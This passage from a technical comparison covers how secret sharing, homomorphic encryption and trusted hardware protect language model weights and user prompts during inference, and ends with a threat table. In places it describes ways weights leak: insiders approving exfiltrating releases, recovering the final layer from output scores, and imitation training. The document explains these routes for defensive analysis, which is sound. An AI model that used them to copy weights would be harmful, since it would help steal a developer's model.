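Attacks have confirmed the second half of that finding. Saini and colleagues' attack on precomputed masks recovered a secret shuffle. Das and colleagues mention further attacks from 2026, including one that recovered weights from a shuffling defence and another that reconstructed inputs from the intermediate values in a split model. A company's disguised weights also stay on the GPU for months, so an attacker can copy them once and keep working on them, whereas each of Slalom's input masks protects only one vector.

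### Weights split between servers

Secret sharing can hide weights from the machines that use them. Suppose the owner splits M between two servers that don't collude. One gets the rows (50, 60) and (70, 80), and the other gets (49, 38) and (30, 21). The two shares add up to M modulo 97, but each share alone is random.

The servers also hold shares of the user's input x = (5, 7) and of a mask b = (20, 30). They reveal x − b = (82, 74) to each other, and each server multiplies this vector by its share of M. The results are (4, 20) and (40, 37), which add up to (44, 57), the vector that Delphi's server computes alone. Each server then adds its share of the correction Mb = (70, 83) to its result, which gives the servers shares of the correct output, (17, 43).

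The correction is harder to prepare than in Slalom or Delphi because neither server knows M. A dealer can supply shares of a random matrix A, of the mask b and of the product Ab. The servers reveal M − A once, when the owner installs the model, and then compute

Mb = (M − A)b + Ab.

Every server has M − A, so each can do its part of this calculation alone. The same matrix A works until the weights change, but every input needs a new b and a new Ab.

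For a 70-billion-parameter model with eight bytes per share, each server would store 560 gigabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for ordinary two-byte weights. Both servers also have to multiply by every weight. This storage and computation are tolerable, but the activation functions still take as much communication as in other MPC systems, and a model of this size would take minutes to generate each token. The weights would be safe from a cloud operator or intruder that can read only one of the two servers. The owner would have to rent the servers from separate companies and trust the companies not to combine the shares.

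### Weights under homomorphic encryption

The owner could instead encrypt the weights with CKKS and let a single server multiply them by the encrypted prompt. A ciphertext with 32,768 slots contains two lists of 65,536 numbers, and each number has as many bits as the modulus. Each weight therefore takes up half a byte for every bit of the modulus. With a 1,000-bit modulus, a 70-billion-parameter model would take up 35 terabytes. Even with a 120-bit modulus, which allows roughly one multiplication, it would take up 4.2 terabytes, more than the memory of 50 H100 GPUs. Every product would also multiply two ciphertexts, which is slower than multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted weight.

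It is also unclear who should hold the decryption key. In the basic scheme, the weights and the prompt must be encrypted under the same key before the server can multiply them. A client with that key could decrypt the whole model if it obtained the encrypted weights from the server, while a model owner with the key could decrypt the prompt. The client and owner could each hold a share of the key and jointly decrypt only the final answer, but then both would have to take part in every request, and FHE would lose some of its main advantage over MPC.

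### Intruders and insiders

An intruder who takes over the host of a confidential GPU should find only encrypted weights. The breach at NEAR AI shows how that protection can fail, because code running inside the TEE can read whatever the model uses. Since every user's prompt also enters the TEE, a flaw in the software that reads prompts could give an outsider a path to the weights. Apple's service reduces this risk by using a dedicated process to interpret incoming network data and keeping the attested keys in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input.

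The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that services built to hide prompts can also protect weights, because a thief would have to break the same boundary to steal either. This is an advantage over a server that keeps weights in plaintext, but one successful attack can expose both the prompts and the weights.

Insiders are harder to stop because some of them have legitimate access. An employee who can approve a new version of the serving software could approve one that sends the weights elsewhere, and it would pass attestation like any other release. The laboratory can reduce this risk by requiring several people to review and sign each version. Researchers also need the weights for training, fine-tuning and experiments, so an employee could copy them from a research machine even if the inference servers are secure. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design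 to inference and warn that an insecure backup could defeat it.

### What security plans require

The research organisation RAND defines five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models with dangerous capabilities whose weights state-backed attackers may try to steal. For these levels, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing when it is available, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain. It sets three conditions:

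- The TEE protects against physical attacks.
- A key that the TEE generates and stores encrypts the weights.
- The developer specifies, audits and signs the code in advance, and the audit confirms that the code does not leak the weights.

Today's server TEEs do not fully meet the condition on physical attacks, because Intel and AMD exclude tampering with the memory connection from their security guarantees. Guards and locked cabinets can partly make up for this, but a determined state may find ways around them. The audit is also difficult, because serving programs such as SGLang are large and change often. Reviewers of NEAR AI's software had noticed the missing password but not the rest of the attack.

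For models that need SL4 or above, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner may want to isolate the weights from the start of training, so that not even its own staff can read them directly. This would address the insider problem better than protecting inference alone, but it would require researchers to work through approved programs.

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* describes GPUs with their own cryptographic identities. A developer could encrypt weights so that only authorised parties' GPUs could decrypt them, and a client could encrypt a prompt directly for the GPUs that serve it. Later confidential GPUs provide much of this, but they still need a CPU TEE to manage them.

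### Extraction through answers

Even a perfect TEE or protocol returns answers that carry information about the weights. The last layer of a language model multiplies an internal vector by a matrix to produce one score for every token in the vocabulary. If the vector has 8,192 entries, every possible list of scores lies in the same 8,192-dimensional space, even if each list contains 100,000 scores. Someone who collects slightly more than 8,192 complete lists can find that space, which reveals the width of the model and the last weight matrix up to a change of coordinates. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this approach to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20.

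Providers can make it harder to recover weights from a model's outputs by returning only the chosen words and not the scores. A competitor can still train its own model to imitate the answers, which copies much of the behaviour without copying the weights. None of the approaches in this comparison prevents such imitation, and they can make it harder to detect, because providers normally detect it by examining prompts and linking accounts.

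A filter inside a TEE can look for suspicious patterns if its designers let it link requests from the same user. Anonymous routing makes this harder, although Google uses anonymous tokens to limit the number of requests per device. An FHE server can count the ciphertexts an account sends, but it cannot distinguish a doctor's questions from prompts designed to copy the model.

### The case for hardware now and for cryptography later

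The best argument for trusted hardware is that it already works at the size of frontier models. Confidential GPUs typically lose only a few percent of their speed with suitable software, while a 70-billion-parameter model would take minutes to hours per token under the cryptographic systems. Most users who reject hardware because of its flaws would therefore send their prompts to an unprotected server. Hardware also lets misuse filters report to the provider, and it is the only practical way to run secret weights on someone else's machines. Andreoletti and colleagues similarly recommend using TEEs today, then adding cryptography to reduce the trust placed in hardware, with FHE as the long-term goal.

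The strongest case for cryptography is data that must stay secret even if the hardware fails. A genome or the name of an intelligence source can remain sensitive for decades. Someone who secretly breaks a TEE can read the plaintext, and the user may never find out. With HE, the operator never has the plaintext or the key, so an attacker who steals Intel's signing keys or puts a circuit board between the processor and its memory gets only ciphertexts from the server. Secrecy then depends on lattice problems staying hard, which for some data is a safer assumption than secure hardware.

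Today this argument is strongest for small models and patient users, such as a hospital that wants to classify records overnight. It doesn't help someone who needs a frontier model's answer. Their main alternative to trusted hardware is to run a model on their own machine. Yaluhin points out that this limits users to weaker models, but it keeps the data away from every operator. Trusted hardware is the practical choice, but it still has gaps. Yaluhin found that all the surveyed TEE schemes ignore side channels, though Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* does warn customers about them.

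The table compares the approaches for a model that runs on rented machines. "Shared weights" means weights split between independent servers, as in the example above.

| Adversary and target | Confidential GPU | Slalom | Two-party protocol like Delphi | Shared weights under MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client, weights | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden; a dishonest client requires extra checks | Hidden if the servers don't help the client |
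| Cloud operator, prompts | Hidden unless the TEE is broken | Hidden unless the TEE is broken | Hidden if the operator follows the protocol | Hidden if the servers follow the protocol and don't collude |
| Cloud operator, weights | Hidden unless the TEE is broken | Exposed | Exposed | Hidden if the servers follow the protocol and don't collude |
| Intruder on one server, prompts | Hidden unless the TEE or its software has a flaw | Hidden unless the TEE or its software has a flaw | Hidden only if the intruder just reads data | Hidden if the intruder just reads data |
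| Intruder on one server, weights | Hidden unless the TEE or its software has a flaw | Exposed | Exposed | Hidden if the intruder just reads data |
| Insider at the model's owner, weights | Hidden only if no other copy is within reach and no one person can approve new code | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed if the insider can reach the original copy |
| Anyone who collects answers, weights | Partly exposed | Partly exposed | Partly exposed | Partly exposed |
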